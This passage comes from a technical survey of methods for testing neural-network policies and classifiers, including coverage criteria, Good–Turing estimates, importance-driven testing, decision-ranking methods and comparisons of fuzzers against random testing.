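*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) was an early sceptical response to reports that tests with high coverage found many faults. Li and colleagues observed that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. The test generators were already searching for adversarial examples, so the search was more likely than the coverage to explain the faults they found. Guo and colleagues add that Li and colleagues found no significant correlation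 between neuron coverage and error rate on natural inputs.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption by trying to raise neuron coverage. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across the neurons. With these they generated 2,095 test suites, containing more than 200,000 pictures, for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of pictures that fooled the network, only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

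Earlier favourable results had a simpler weakness, which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. Enlarging the test set would probably have raised coverage whatever inputs were added, but researchers had added adversarial examples, seen coverage rise, and concluded that coverage responds to such inputs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 ordinary pictures gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5%.

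They therefore fixed the size of each test set at 1,000 inputs. For each network and attack method, they drew 500 sets with varying shares of adversarial examples and checked whether the sets with more of them had higher coverage. They made 29 comparisons across nine combinations of network and data, which included image classifiers, steering networks and a speech recogniser. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial examples in one comparison and a negative correlation in 13. The best of the five neuron criteria, which counts only outputs above the training range, reached a moderate correlation in five comparisons.

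Surprise coverage did better. One version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples for five of the nine networks, and the correlation reached 0.99 for the steering networks. But the result depended heavily on the upper limit on surprise, which nobody knows how to choose. When Chen and colleagues lowered that limit to leave out the most unusual inputs, the correlation for a network that reads digits fell from about 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08.

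On test sets of only natural inputs, none of the seven criteria correlated even moderately with the share of errors for any network. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several networks made few errors on natural inputs and the test sets hardly differed in how many errors they contained. Even so, the favourable results for surprise coverage mainly show that it can detect manipulated inputs, and a policy in ordinary use may fail on natural ones.

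There is less evidence for policies. According to Guo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that policies earned less reward in tests with higher coverage of states and actions. This is mildly encouraging, although a low reward is not necessarily a failure.

The replication of MDPFuzz is more discouraging. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting situations, alters one slightly, and runs the policy from the altered situation. It adds that situation to the pool if the policy earned less reward than before or, under its coverage rule, if the run counts as new behaviour. Pang and colleagues had compared MDPFuzz with a version that uses only the reward, in twelve-hour campaigns on four tasks, and reported that the coverage rule helped find more failures.

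Mazouni and colleagues found serious errors in the published code. In a task where several agents navigate together, the program stored the situation at the end of each run in the pool instead of the one at the start, so later tests began where earlier ones had finished. In a walking task, about one in five alterations changed nothing. The code included the simpler version for only one task, and that version wasted testing time calculating coverage it didn't use. The published code's settings differ from those Pang and colleagues reported, so it may not be the code they originally ran.

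Mazouni and colleagues then reimplemented both fuzzers, added three tasks, and tried a range of settings for the coverage rule. In most cases, the version without coverage, which keeps a situation when the policy does worse from it, found more failures than the version that looks for novelty.

Guo and colleagues review 19 empirical studies and conclude that more structural coverage does not necessarily reveal more errors. They report somewhat better evidence that neuron coverage reflects variety, since it rises with the number of different classes in a test set, particularly when there are few classes. The research they survey is narrow, with 64 of the 89 papers using the same collection of handwritten digits and few dealing with policies.

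### Estimating what the tests have not seen

Calculating a coverage fraction requires a complete list of the items to be covered. Ecologists lack such a list when they sample insects in a rainforest without knowing how many species live there, but they can still estimate the chance that the next insect will belong to a species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. Each test corresponds to a sampled insect, and its species is whatever class the tester assigns it to, such as the path it takes through the program.

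The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

probability that the next test belongs to an unseen class ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of classes that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the warehouse company sorts its 1,000 random deliveries by the sequence of manoeuvres, and six sequences occurred only once. The estimate is 6/1,000, so about 0.6% of future deliveries will involve a sequence that the tests have not shown.

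The derivation of the formula starts with a class of probability q, which appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × q × (1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves q × (1 − q)^(n−1), the probability that the first n − 1 tests miss the class and the last one hits it. Summed over all classes, this is the average chance that the last of n tests shows a new class. The tester doesn't need a list of classes, and each class is weighted by how often it occurs.

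If no test has failed and every kind of failure would form a class of its own, all failures belong to unseen classes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the probability that the next test reveals an error. It is not a confidence bound, however, because the formula is right on average but can be badly wrong for a single series of tests. Suppose the only classes are "collision" and "no collision", and the robot's true failure probability is about 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 deliveries without a collision, the estimate is zero because no class has appeared exactly once. About 9% of series of 1,000 deliveries would contain exactly one collision, and the estimate would then be 0.1%, ten times the true failure probability.

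A finer classification provides more information for the estimate. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare classes already found carry information about the ones still missing. To check this, he ran a widely used fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of tests grew. For the warehouse robot, the rule of three still gives a tighter upper limit on the failure rate, 0.3% instead of 0.6%, with a stated confidence level. The Good–Turing figure is more useful for judging how often the robot will do something nobody has yet seen it do.

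The formula assumes that all tests are independent draws from the same distribution. A guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because it uses earlier results to choose later tests. If it makes many slight variations of a rare test, a class that had appeared once may soon appear 20 times. That class no longer counts towards f₁, so the estimate falls even though the tests have explored nothing else. Böhme found that the estimates stayed reasonably accurate with his fuzzer, and he sketches ways to correct for this bias. Even a corrected estimate applies only to the tests that the fuzzer would produce next. If the company ran all 1,000 trials at the junction, the estimate would give the chance of seeing something new at the junction, not in deliveries generally.

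The robot may also handle an unseen class, such as a new sequence of turns, without failing, so most of the 0.6% may be harmless. But it can fail in a class that has already appeared in the tests. A thousand random deliveries include about ten through the junction, so a tester who sorts them by route will count the junction as seen, even though one in 100 deliveries there ends in a collision.

### What a coverage figure supports

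If the company's list has two items, ordinary deliveries and deliveries through the junction, two trials give 100% coverage. The robot has a 99% chance of completing both without a collision. The company can then truthfully say it has tested both kinds of delivery, but it will have learned almost nothing about how often the robot collides.

A low coverage figure can be more useful than a high one. If none of the trials had passed the junction, where 99% of the collisions in this example happen, coverage would be 50%, and the tester would know that one kind of delivery had gone untested. The tester could find this gap without seeing any failures, but only if someone had put the junction on the list.

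Coverage therefore describes where the tester has looked, and it is more informative when reported with the number of tests each item received. If ten trials at the junction produce no collisions, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability there is 26%. With 300 collision-free trials, it would be 1%.

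## How can situations be ranked by how much the policy's decision matters?

A coverage figure gives every item the same weight. But a robot beside a drop may fall if it turns the wrong way, whereas in an empty hall it can safely turn either way, so a tester with few tests should test the robot near the drop first. *State importance* measures how much the decision taken in a state can change the chance of a safe outcome.

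Pranger and colleagues use it as the basis for a test procedure called importance-driven testing. The tester calculates the importance of every state from a model of the environment, tests the policy in the most important ones, adds the resulting actions to the model and calculates again. Each test is usually a single *query*, in which the tester gives the network a state and records the action it chooses, without running an episode.

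### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

The tester needs a Markov decision process that describes the environment, a safety property such as "never touches the lava", and a threshold δ, the lowest acceptable probability of satisfying that property. For every state s, a program called a model checker then computes two probabilities of staying safe from s onwards:

e_opt(s) = the highest probability that any policy consistent with the answers so far could achieve,

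e_pes(s) = the lowest probability that any such policy could have.

Before the first query, every possible policy is consistent with the answers, so the two estimates can be far apart. The optimistic estimate for taking a particular action a in state s is an average over the states that may follow:

e_opt(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × e_opt(s′), summed over all next states s′.

The rank of a state is the largest difference between any two of its actions:

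rank(s) = max e_opt(s, a) − min e_opt(s, a), over the actions a available in s.

A rank of 0.5 means that the worst action lowers the probability of staying safe by 50 percentage points compared with the best action, even if the policy acts optimally afterwards.

The tester queries the policy in the highest-ranked states and deletes from the model every action the policy did not choose there. Each deletion leaves fewer policies consistent with the answers, so the optimistic estimate never rises and the pessimistic estimate never falls. A state counts as safe once e_pes(s) reaches δ, and as unsafe once e_opt(s) is below δ. The tester stops when the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance in every state, or when the query budget runs out. The process always ends, because after the tester has queried every state, only one policy remains and the estimates are equal.

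The pessimistic estimate can prove that the policy is safe even from a state the tester never queried. It assumes the most dangerous action wherever the policy's choice is unknown, which gives the minimum probability of staying safe over all policies consistent with the answers. The real policy is one of these, so its probability of staying safe is at least that minimum. If the minimum is at least δ, the policy is safe from that state whatever it does in unqueried states.

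### An example with three states

Suppose a robot can go from its start to either the edge or open ground. At the edge, "forward" takes it into a hazard half the time and to open ground otherwise, while "back" always takes it to open ground. On open ground, every action is safe. The tester requires that the robot never reach the hazard, so δ is 1.

| State | Estimates before any query (pessimistic, optimistic) | Rank | Estimates if the policy answers "back" at the edge | Estimates if it answers "forward" | New rank after "forward" |
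|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Start | 0.5, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |

The edge has the highest rank, so the tester queries it first. If the policy's action there is "back", that one result proves all three states safe, and the tester doesn't need to find out which way the robot goes from the start.

If the policy chooses "forward", the edge is unsafe. Going there now halves the robot's chance of staying safe, so the rank of the start rises from 0 to 0.5 and the tester queries it next. The start is safe if the policy sends the robot toward open ground and unsafe if it sends the robot toward the edge. In a larger environment this repeats, and the unsafe region grows backwards from the hazard until the tester has found every state from which the policy leads to the hazard.

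The example also shows why the rank uses the optimistic estimate. With the pessimistic estimate, the start would have ranked 0.5 from the beginning, level with the edge, and the tester might have wasted a query on it. The optimistic estimate directs the first queries to the last decisions that can still prevent an accident.

The two estimates also bound the failure probability p. If μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, then p lies between 1 − Σ μ(s) × e_opt(s) and 1 − Σ μ(s) × e_pes(s). If every episode begins at the start, these limits are 0 and 0.5 before any query, and both are 0 after the answer "back". Unlike a confidence bound, the limits carry no 5% risk of error, but they hold only if the model is correct. They may also be too far apart to be useful. With a tolerance of 0.05, the gap could still be almost five percentage points, about 500 times the warehouse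 robot's failure probability.

### Results on a grid, a drone and a city map

On the lava grid with 196 states, Pranger and colleagues tested two policies that differed only in whether training always started from the same state or from states drawn at random. They required safety to be certain and queried at most ten states per round. For the policy trained from a fixed start, they classified all 196 states with 33 queries in five rounds, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. With the same model but a random query order, they had to query almost the entire grid. The policy trained from random starts took one round and was safe from every state where safety was possible.

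The ranking does not account for how often a state occurs in use, so 51 unsafe states out of 196 is not a failure rate. The policy may never reach some of those states from its usual start, and there may be others from which no policy could be sure of avoiding the lava.

The drone task had 25,517 states and required the drone to avoid buildings and stay within its area with at least 95% probability. Each of five wind strengths had its own policy, designed to be safe. Under the three weaker winds, testing proved the policies safe wherever safety was possible. Under the two stronger winds, it found 15 and 775 states from which the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed. Random testing with 50,000 queries also found many failures under these two winds, but a passed test proves nothing about the surrounding states.

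Ranking sped up evaluation most when the wind was weakest. A full evaluation then took 269 seconds with ranking and 1,793 without it, so ranking made it almost seven times as fast. Under the strongest wind, it took 2,422 seconds with ranking and 4,016 without it, which is less than twice as fast. Querying the policy took only 0.02 of the 269 seconds because the network is small, and most of the benefit came from updating the model fewer times.

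The same method can test performance instead of safety if the estimates are of expected reward. On a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, each policy had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Using the ranking, the tester focused on the crossings, where a wrong turn makes the route longer. One policy made wrong decisions at several of them. Another drove optimally from everywhere on the map, and testing it took about the same time with or without the ranking.

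### Grouping similar states

Skiing has about 2.2 million states, and testing all the important ones would take many runs. Pranger and colleagues took the states with a rank above 0.8, grouped similar ones into clusters, and tested a randomly chosen 20% of each cluster with a short run from each chosen state. They marked a whole cluster as unsafe if any of its runs ended in a collision, and as safe otherwise.

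Clustering the states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, with clusters averaging 25 states. Larger clusters saved less. A single failure in a cluster of 150 marks all 150 states as unsafe, so the region treated as unsafe becomes too large and the tester has to run more tests around it. Computing time fell by only about a third, from 127 minutes to 86, because the estimates still had to cover the whole state space. The policy avoided collisions unless a test placed it too close to an obstacle.

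Clustering loses the guarantee because a verdict of "safe" now rests on a sample. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester tries five, the chance of missing it is 80%. With three unsafe states, the chance of missing all of them is still about 50%. The error can also spread, because once the tester marks a cluster as safe, the model counts reaching it as a safe outcome, which raises the pessimistic estimates of the states that lead there. A state outside the cluster may then appear to be proven safe when the proof depends on an untested assumption.

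### What the method requires

Every guarantee from this method depends on the model. Suppose that in the three-state example people sometimes cross the open ground and one visit in 100 ends in a collision, but the model omits this. Open ground still ranks 0, so the tester never queries it, and the answer "back" still yields a proof that all three states are safe. More queries would not expose the mistake, because they show only what the policy would do, not what would happen next. For the warehouse robot, the junction would rank high only if someone had modelled the traffic there.

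The model must also have a finite number of states, and the computer has to process every state in each round. Computing time grows with the size of the model and the number of steps ahead. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of states, a calculation that took 127 minutes for Skiing would take about 110 years for the 10^12 cells of the drone with 12 state variables.

Finally, the policy must be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, so the tester needs to observe its action in each state only once. If the policy chose at random, the tester would have to estimate how often it takes each action, and it would be wrong to delete the other actions from the model after seeing one. Pranger and colleagues leave random policies, coarser models for larger problems and models learned from data to future work.

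### Rankings from altered runs

Without a model, a tester can estimate a decision's importance by interfering with the policy and observing the results. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) borrow fault localisation, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary programs. It treats a line of code as suspicious if the line runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. Applied to a policy, it treats a decision as suspicious if replacing that decision is common in failing runs and rare in passing ones.

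The tester runs the policy many times. Whenever a run reaches a new state, the program decides at random whether to follow the policy there or to replace its action with a default, such as repeating the previous action or choosing one at random. It keeps to that decision if the run returns to the same state. The tester then counts, for each state, how many runs passed and failed with the policy's own action and how many did so with the default. Pouget and colleagues combine four formulas for turning these counts into a score. One of them, Tarantula, gives the following if the replacement is the suspect:

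score = F / (F + P),

where F is the share of failing runs that contained the replacement and P is the share of passing runs that did.

Suppose 200 runs reach the edge in the three-state example, and in 100 of them a random action replaces the policy's choice. If the policy's choice is to go back, the 100 unaltered runs all pass and about 25 of the altered ones fail. F is then 25/25 and P is 75/175, which gives a score of 0.70. A state where the replacement makes no difference scores 0.5.

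Nobody can calculate the correct ranking for a large task, so Pouget and colleagues checked theirs indirectly. They built simplified policies that kept the original action only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, they needed to keep the original action in 31% of states to recover 90% of the original reward, compared with 65% when they ranked states at random. In the Atari game Breakout, 10% of states was enough. In six of 23 Atari games, the simplified policies never reached 90% of the original reward, partly because the runs had missed too many states.

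The share of states where the original action is needed can understate how many decisions matter. In the game DemonAttack, the simplified policy needed the original action in only 20% of states, but those states made up 98% of its steps because it rarely visited the others. In CartPole, the original action was needed in only 22% of steps, so relatively few decisions mattered.

In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) directly estimate the causal effect of each decision instead of using the counts. They compare the expected reward when the policy takes its own action in a situation with the expected reward when it takes a random action there and then continues as usual. On 20 grids with lava, this ranking performed about as well as fault localisation. They call the result preliminary and argue mainly that their score is easier to interpret.

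Scoring states one at a time can miss decisions that matter only together. If a robot has two chances to brake, replacing either decision does little harm as long as the robot brakes at the other. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) therefore scores groups of states, which Levin and Chockler argue describes importance more accurately. Importance-driven testing instead gives the first chance a rank of 0 and the last one a high rank, and testing the policy at the last chance may be enough to assess both decisions.

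For a tester looking for failures, these rankings have a more serious weakness, because they measure how much the policy's action helps. Suppose the policy goes forward at the edge, which is the mistake the tester wants to find. It then stays safe half the time, while a random action would keep it safe 75% of the time. Measured from the edge, with a safe outcome worth 1, the causal effect is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the Tarantula score falls to 0.36. Both scores rank the edge below open ground, where decisions make no difference, so a tester who works down the list from the top would reach the worst decision last.

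Ranking by the size of the effect, whatever its sign, would solve this problem. StateMask, a method described in *RICE* (2024), partly does this. It trains a second network to choose the steps at which a random action can replace the policy's without changing the total reward, and it penalises gains in reward as much as losses.

### Rankings from the policy's own estimates

Running a policy thousands of times with altered actions is expensive. Many policies come with a cheaper source of information, because their training also produces an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

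max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the average are over all actions and t is a threshold that the user chooses. Other versions subtract the second-best value, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) does, or the lowest. The calculation requires no extra runs.

Ranking situations by the gap between the policy's reward estimates for different actions works only if those estimates are right, and they are least trustworthy where the policy is wrong. If a driving policy has not learned that red lights matter, its estimates for stopping and driving on will be similar, and the red light will rank low. Similarly, when a robot is at an edge, its policy might expect a reward of 1.00 from going forward and 0.98 from going back. The tester would conclude from the small gap that the decision hardly matters, although it determines whether the robot stays safe.

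People may not notice when a set of critical states omits an important one. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants different sets of critical states for the video game Pong. Participants trusted the policy much less when a set contained a state with a wrong action, but their stated trust did not fall significantly when the set merely lacked an important state.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such gaps predict trouble in BeamRider, a game in which the player flies a spaceship. They tested two agents trained with different algorithms. For one they used the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values, and for the other the corresponding gap between the log-probabilities of its actions. Just before the ship was destroyed, the gap was among the top 5% of all gaps in 22% of cases for the first agent and 47% for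 the second. Both rates are far above the 5% expected by chance, but a tester who examined only the top 5% would have missed more than half of the fatal moments for either agent. In some of those moments the ship may already have been beyond saving, in which case a small gap would be correct.

Earlier evaluations could easily overlook such misses because researchers usually disturbed the policy at the moments with the highest scores and checked whether it did badly. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) points out that this exposes wrongly high scores but not wrongly low ones. The paper therefore compares the scores with a measured quantity, the average loss of reward when random actions replace the policy's for a given number of steps. Measuring it takes many repeated runs, and the simulator must be able to return to a saved state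 or replay the episode up to it.

A more recent test suggests that gaps between the estimated values of actions are informative only when they are large. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a trained critic estimated the value of the states that candidate actions led to. It ordered the actions correctly 53% of the time when the gap was in the smaller half, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time when the gap was in the largest quarter. The comparison was noisy because it estimated each action's true chance of success from only three continuations.

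A tester can also use estimates that don't come from the policy. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses the tester's values to find the critical states, then checks what the policy does in them. This method is similar to importance-driven testing, and both assume that the tester can say what the right action would be.

### Recent alternatives

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate importance by sampling from the policy itself. *CARL* (2025), which concerns the training of software agents, draws a new action in one state, leaves everything else unchanged and records how much the final reward varies. The reward hardly varied in more than half of the states. In about 10%, its standard deviation was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for an outcome scored as 0 or 1. *DiVeR* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images and written instructions, avoids these extra runs.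 It samples several candidate actions and measures how much they differ. They differ little when the arm moves through free space and more just before it grasps an object, and this variation correlates with importance measured from actual runs.

Both methods treat disagreement among the policy's possible actions as a sign of importance, but one of the definitions that Huang and colleagues propose uses agreement instead. Their policies were trained to act as randomly as possible without losing reward, so a firm choice meant that the choice mattered. A policy without such training may choose firmly even where the choice doesn't matter. Sampling the policy's actions to look for disagreement also cannot reveal a confident mistake. If the policy always goes forward at the edge, sampling again gives the same action, and the state scores zero.

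| Method | What the tester needs | Score of the edge if the policy always goes back | Score if it always goes forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-driven testing | A complete model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fault localisation (Tarantula, neutral value 0.5) | Many altered runs | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Causal effect | Runs with a random action at the edge | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gap between the best and average value | The policy's value estimates | 0.25, if they are correct | 0.01, if they are 1.00 and 0.98 |
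| Drawing the policy's action again | Repeated runs from the edge | 0 | 0 |

Only the model-based rank gives the edge the same positive score in both columns, because it depends on what the environment allows, not on what this policy does there.

Other recent work uses a second agent to find what the policy's own behaviour does not show. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) describes a method for robots that learn from demonstrations. The method trains an adversary to add small disturbances to the policy's actions and a cautious critic to estimate their effect, then scores each state in the demonstrations. It needs no model of the environment, but the adversary has to practise on the task, and states missing from the demonstrations get no score.

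Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, compare several policies on the same situation. They define the situation's difficulty as the share of policies that fail, provided that at least one succeeds. If four out of five policies fail, the difficulty is 0.8. If all five fail, it is 0, because the situation may be impossible. This condition excludes impossible situations without a model, but it also excludes any situation where all five policies fail for the same avoidable reason. In four environments, tests chosen this way exposed more weaknesses than tests chosen with a single policy. With five policies, each candidate situation takes five episodes instead of one.

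### Do the most important states contain the failures?

A policy can act correctly in an important state, and training tends to correct the most serious mistakes first. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a poor CartPole policy in the 10% of states ranked most important for the good one. The two policies chose the same action in 80% of those states and differed mostly in lower-ranked ones. A tester who checked only the top-ranked states would have found the policies much more alike than their results suggested. This was an early experiment on one simple task, and it ranked states by their importance to reward, not safety.

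Importance-driven testing is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't treat unqueried states as passed. If the budget runs out after the top 10%, the remaining states keep their pessimistic estimates, and any that the answers haven't settled stay undecided. A model-free ranking gives the tester an order for testing states but doesn't classify the ones left untested. If the warehouse company used one to choose 100 situations and the robot handled all of them correctly, the company would have no evidence about the rest, only the assumption that decisions there matter less.

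## How are failures found without a model of the environment, and does guided search beat random testing?

Without a model of the environment, a tester can still run the policy, see how well it does and use the result to choose the next test. Most search methods repeatedly pick an earlier test case, alter it slightly, run the policy on the new case, score the run, and keep the case if the score is promising. Guided search should beat random testing if failures are clustered or surrounded by near-failures, because the search can then approach them step by step.

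### What each method changes in the loop

Fuzzers such as MDPFuzz, described earlier, alter the starting situation and score the resulting run by the policy's reward. CureFuzz adds a score for unfamiliarity. It trains a neural network to copy the output of a second, fixed network in the situations tested so far. The copy is less accurate in unfamiliar situations, so its error indicates how new a situation is.

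*Genetic searches* keep a population of test cases and breed new ones from the best. STARLA breeds whole episodes, starting from recorded ones, and favours those that a trained predictor rates as likely failures. The policy doesn't have to run during the search. But *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the result may be an episode the policy would never produce, so the tester has to check it afterwards. Indago also uses a predictor, but to search for starting situations that are likely to lead to failure, and it runs the policy only on those it finally proposes.

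*Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the likeliest path to a failure. It alters chance events during the run, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. A second learning program chooses these events, and its reward is

log p(z₁) + log p(z₂) + … + log p(z_T), plus a bonus if the run fails,

where p(z_t) is the probability of the event at step t. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a likelier sequence of events earns more. Suppose a robot collides if a worker steps out (1 in 100) just as a sensor misreads (1 in 50), and also if three sensors that each misread once in 100 do so together. These paths have probabilities of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in a million, and the search prefers the likelier one. The tester needs a simulator that allows control over the chance events, and a probability for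 each event. The result is the probability of a single path, whereas the failure probability p adds up all the paths that end in failure.

### One iteration of a quality-diversity search

*Quality-diversity search* keeps the worst run for each kind of behaviour, so that it doesn't fill its memory with versions of the same crash. Mazouni and colleagues applied it to Lunar Lander, a game in which the policy has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Each test case sets the horizontal and vertical force on the craft at the start. The search classifies behaviour by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. It divides the possible behaviours into a 50 × 50 grid and keeps at most one test case per cell.

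With invented results, one iteration could go like this:

1. The program picks a stored test case with forces of 400 and −250. In that run, the craft touched down at position 0.13 with a speed of 0.31, and the policy earned a reward of 210.
2. It changes the forces slightly, to 430 and −270.
3. It runs the policy from there. The craft touches down at position 0.15 with a speed of 0.31, and the reward is 140.
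4. If the cells are 0.04 wide and this one extends from 0.12 to 0.16, both runs belong in the same cell. The new run earned less, so it replaces the old one.

If the craft had touched down at 0.21, the new case would have belonged in another cell, and the program would have stored it there if that cell was empty, regardless of its reward. After the search, the tester picks out the cases in the grid that ended in a crash.

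Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot must cross uneven ground, quality-diversity search found 30% more failures than random testing. It found up to three times as many in Lunar Lander and 12% more in a game where a taxi collects passengers. MDPFuzz found 17% more than random testing in BipedalWalker, about as many in Lunar Lander and 27% fewer in the taxi game. A variant that ignored reward and looked only for new behaviour found 56% more than random testing in BipedalWalker, the best result there, but 23% fewer in the taxi game.

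### When is a failure the policy's fault?

A search for bad outcomes may find situations that no policy could survive. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, therefore count a failure as a bug only if some other policy would have avoided it. Accelerating towards a wall is a bug, but being hit by an object is not if no driver could have prevented it. They note that earlier work on safety testing mostly treated every unsafe run as a bug.

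An engineer who knows that a run contains a bug may still not know which decision to correct. If the car turned a corner 27 steps before it accelerated towards the wall, the state at the corner is also a bug under this definition, because a different policy could still have driven safely from there. Jain and colleagues define a *fault* more narrowly, as a decision that takes the policy from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none can. They look for faults by working backwards along the failed run. They can also ask whether some safe policy differs from the tested one in at most one decision per run, in which case correcting a single decision is enough.

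Any test needs a *test oracle*, a rule or program that decides whether the result counts as a bug. The oracles of Jain and colleagues search for a safe alternative policy, so they need a list of the possible outcomes of each action. That policy must be safe under every outcome, however unlikely. In a warehouse where a worker could conceivably run into the robot whatever it did, no state would count as safe, and the oracles would report no bugs even for a policy that collided in half its runs. For such environments a tester would have to compare probabilities instead, as importance-driven testing does with its threshold δ.

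Another kind of oracle reruns the policy on an easier version of the task. Mazouni and colleagues describe how Eniser and colleagues use this idea. If a policy reaches its goal with an obstacle in the way but crashes once the obstacle is removed, the crash was avoidable, because the earlier route would still have worked.

In complex simulators, the practical way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to run an independently trained reference policy from the same start. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if the reference policy completes the task and the tested policy does not. Their reference policy failed 2.5% of 1,000 random driving tests, so the check will discard some avoidable crashes because both policies made a mistake. If the outcome depends on chance, the check can also count an unavoidable crash because the reference policy was lucky.

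The check can remove a large share of the failures a search reports. Betten and colleagues took failures that MDPFuzz had found in four simple video games and ran other strong policies from the same starts. At least one of these policies survived in 89% of the cases in Seaquest, but in only 38% in Space Invaders. The researchers suspect that many of the cases that none of them survived were impossible.

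### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in July 2026. They gave five guided methods and random testing 12 hours each on the same hardware, in three environments, and repeated every run five times. The environments were Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and two harder ones, BipedalWalker and the driving simulator CARLA. The tested policies failed in 1.1% of random tests in Mountain Car, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA.

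Besides CureFuzz and the corrected version of MDPFuzz, the comparison included QDFuzz, which uses quality-diversity search, and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. G-Model generates test cases with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. All figures are averages and include only crashes that passed the check with the reference policy.

| Method | Crashes, Mountain Car | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Crashes per 1,000 tests, BipedalWalker | Behaviour clusters, BipedalWalker | Behaviour clusters, CARLA |
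|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 18 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 33 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 56 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 11 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 13 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but in Mountain Car its lead over random testing was only 2%. Random testing came second in both simpler environments, ahead of four guided methods, but fourth in CARLA.

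The CARLA figures are much less certain than the others. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was 55% of its average, or about 160 crashes. With five repetitions, the standard error is about 72, so MDPFuzz's lead of 134 over random testing is less than two standard errors. QDFuzz varied even more, and its lead of 38 over random testing could easily be due to chance.

Random testing did well largely because it is fast. In BipedalWalker it completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time calculating coverage, completed 7,400. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard starting situations so readily that they ran out before the time was up. In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 situations and found 1,000 crashes, with almost no variation between repetitions, which suggests that it dropped each situation after a single crash.

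For a tester with a fixed number of trials, crashes per test is a better measure. QDFuzz found three times as many crashes per test as random testing in BipedalWalker, although it found fewer crashes in 12 hours. But this is an average over more than 130,000 tests, and a search needs many tests to find the promising regions. Over the 5,000 tests that Mazouni and colleagues allowed in the same environment, quality-diversity search gained only 30%. With 1,000 trials, the warehouse company would probably gain even less.

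### What counts as a different failure?

The crash counts depend on the rule for deciding whether two crashes are the same. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if either the starting situation or the path to the crash differs. If a car hits the same obstacle from two slightly different starting points, they count two crashes, because the policy may have misjudged the distance in one case and reacted too slowly in the other. In practice the rule merges few crashes. Random testing recorded a unique crash in 1.8% of its BipedalWalker tests, about the same as the policy's failure rate.

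A method that makes small changes to known failures benefits from such a rule, because most of the variations will also fail. To measure variety separately, Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by how the robot or car moved. In BipedalWalker, the examples they inspected from one group were forward falls after slow, unsteady walking, and those from another were backward falls.

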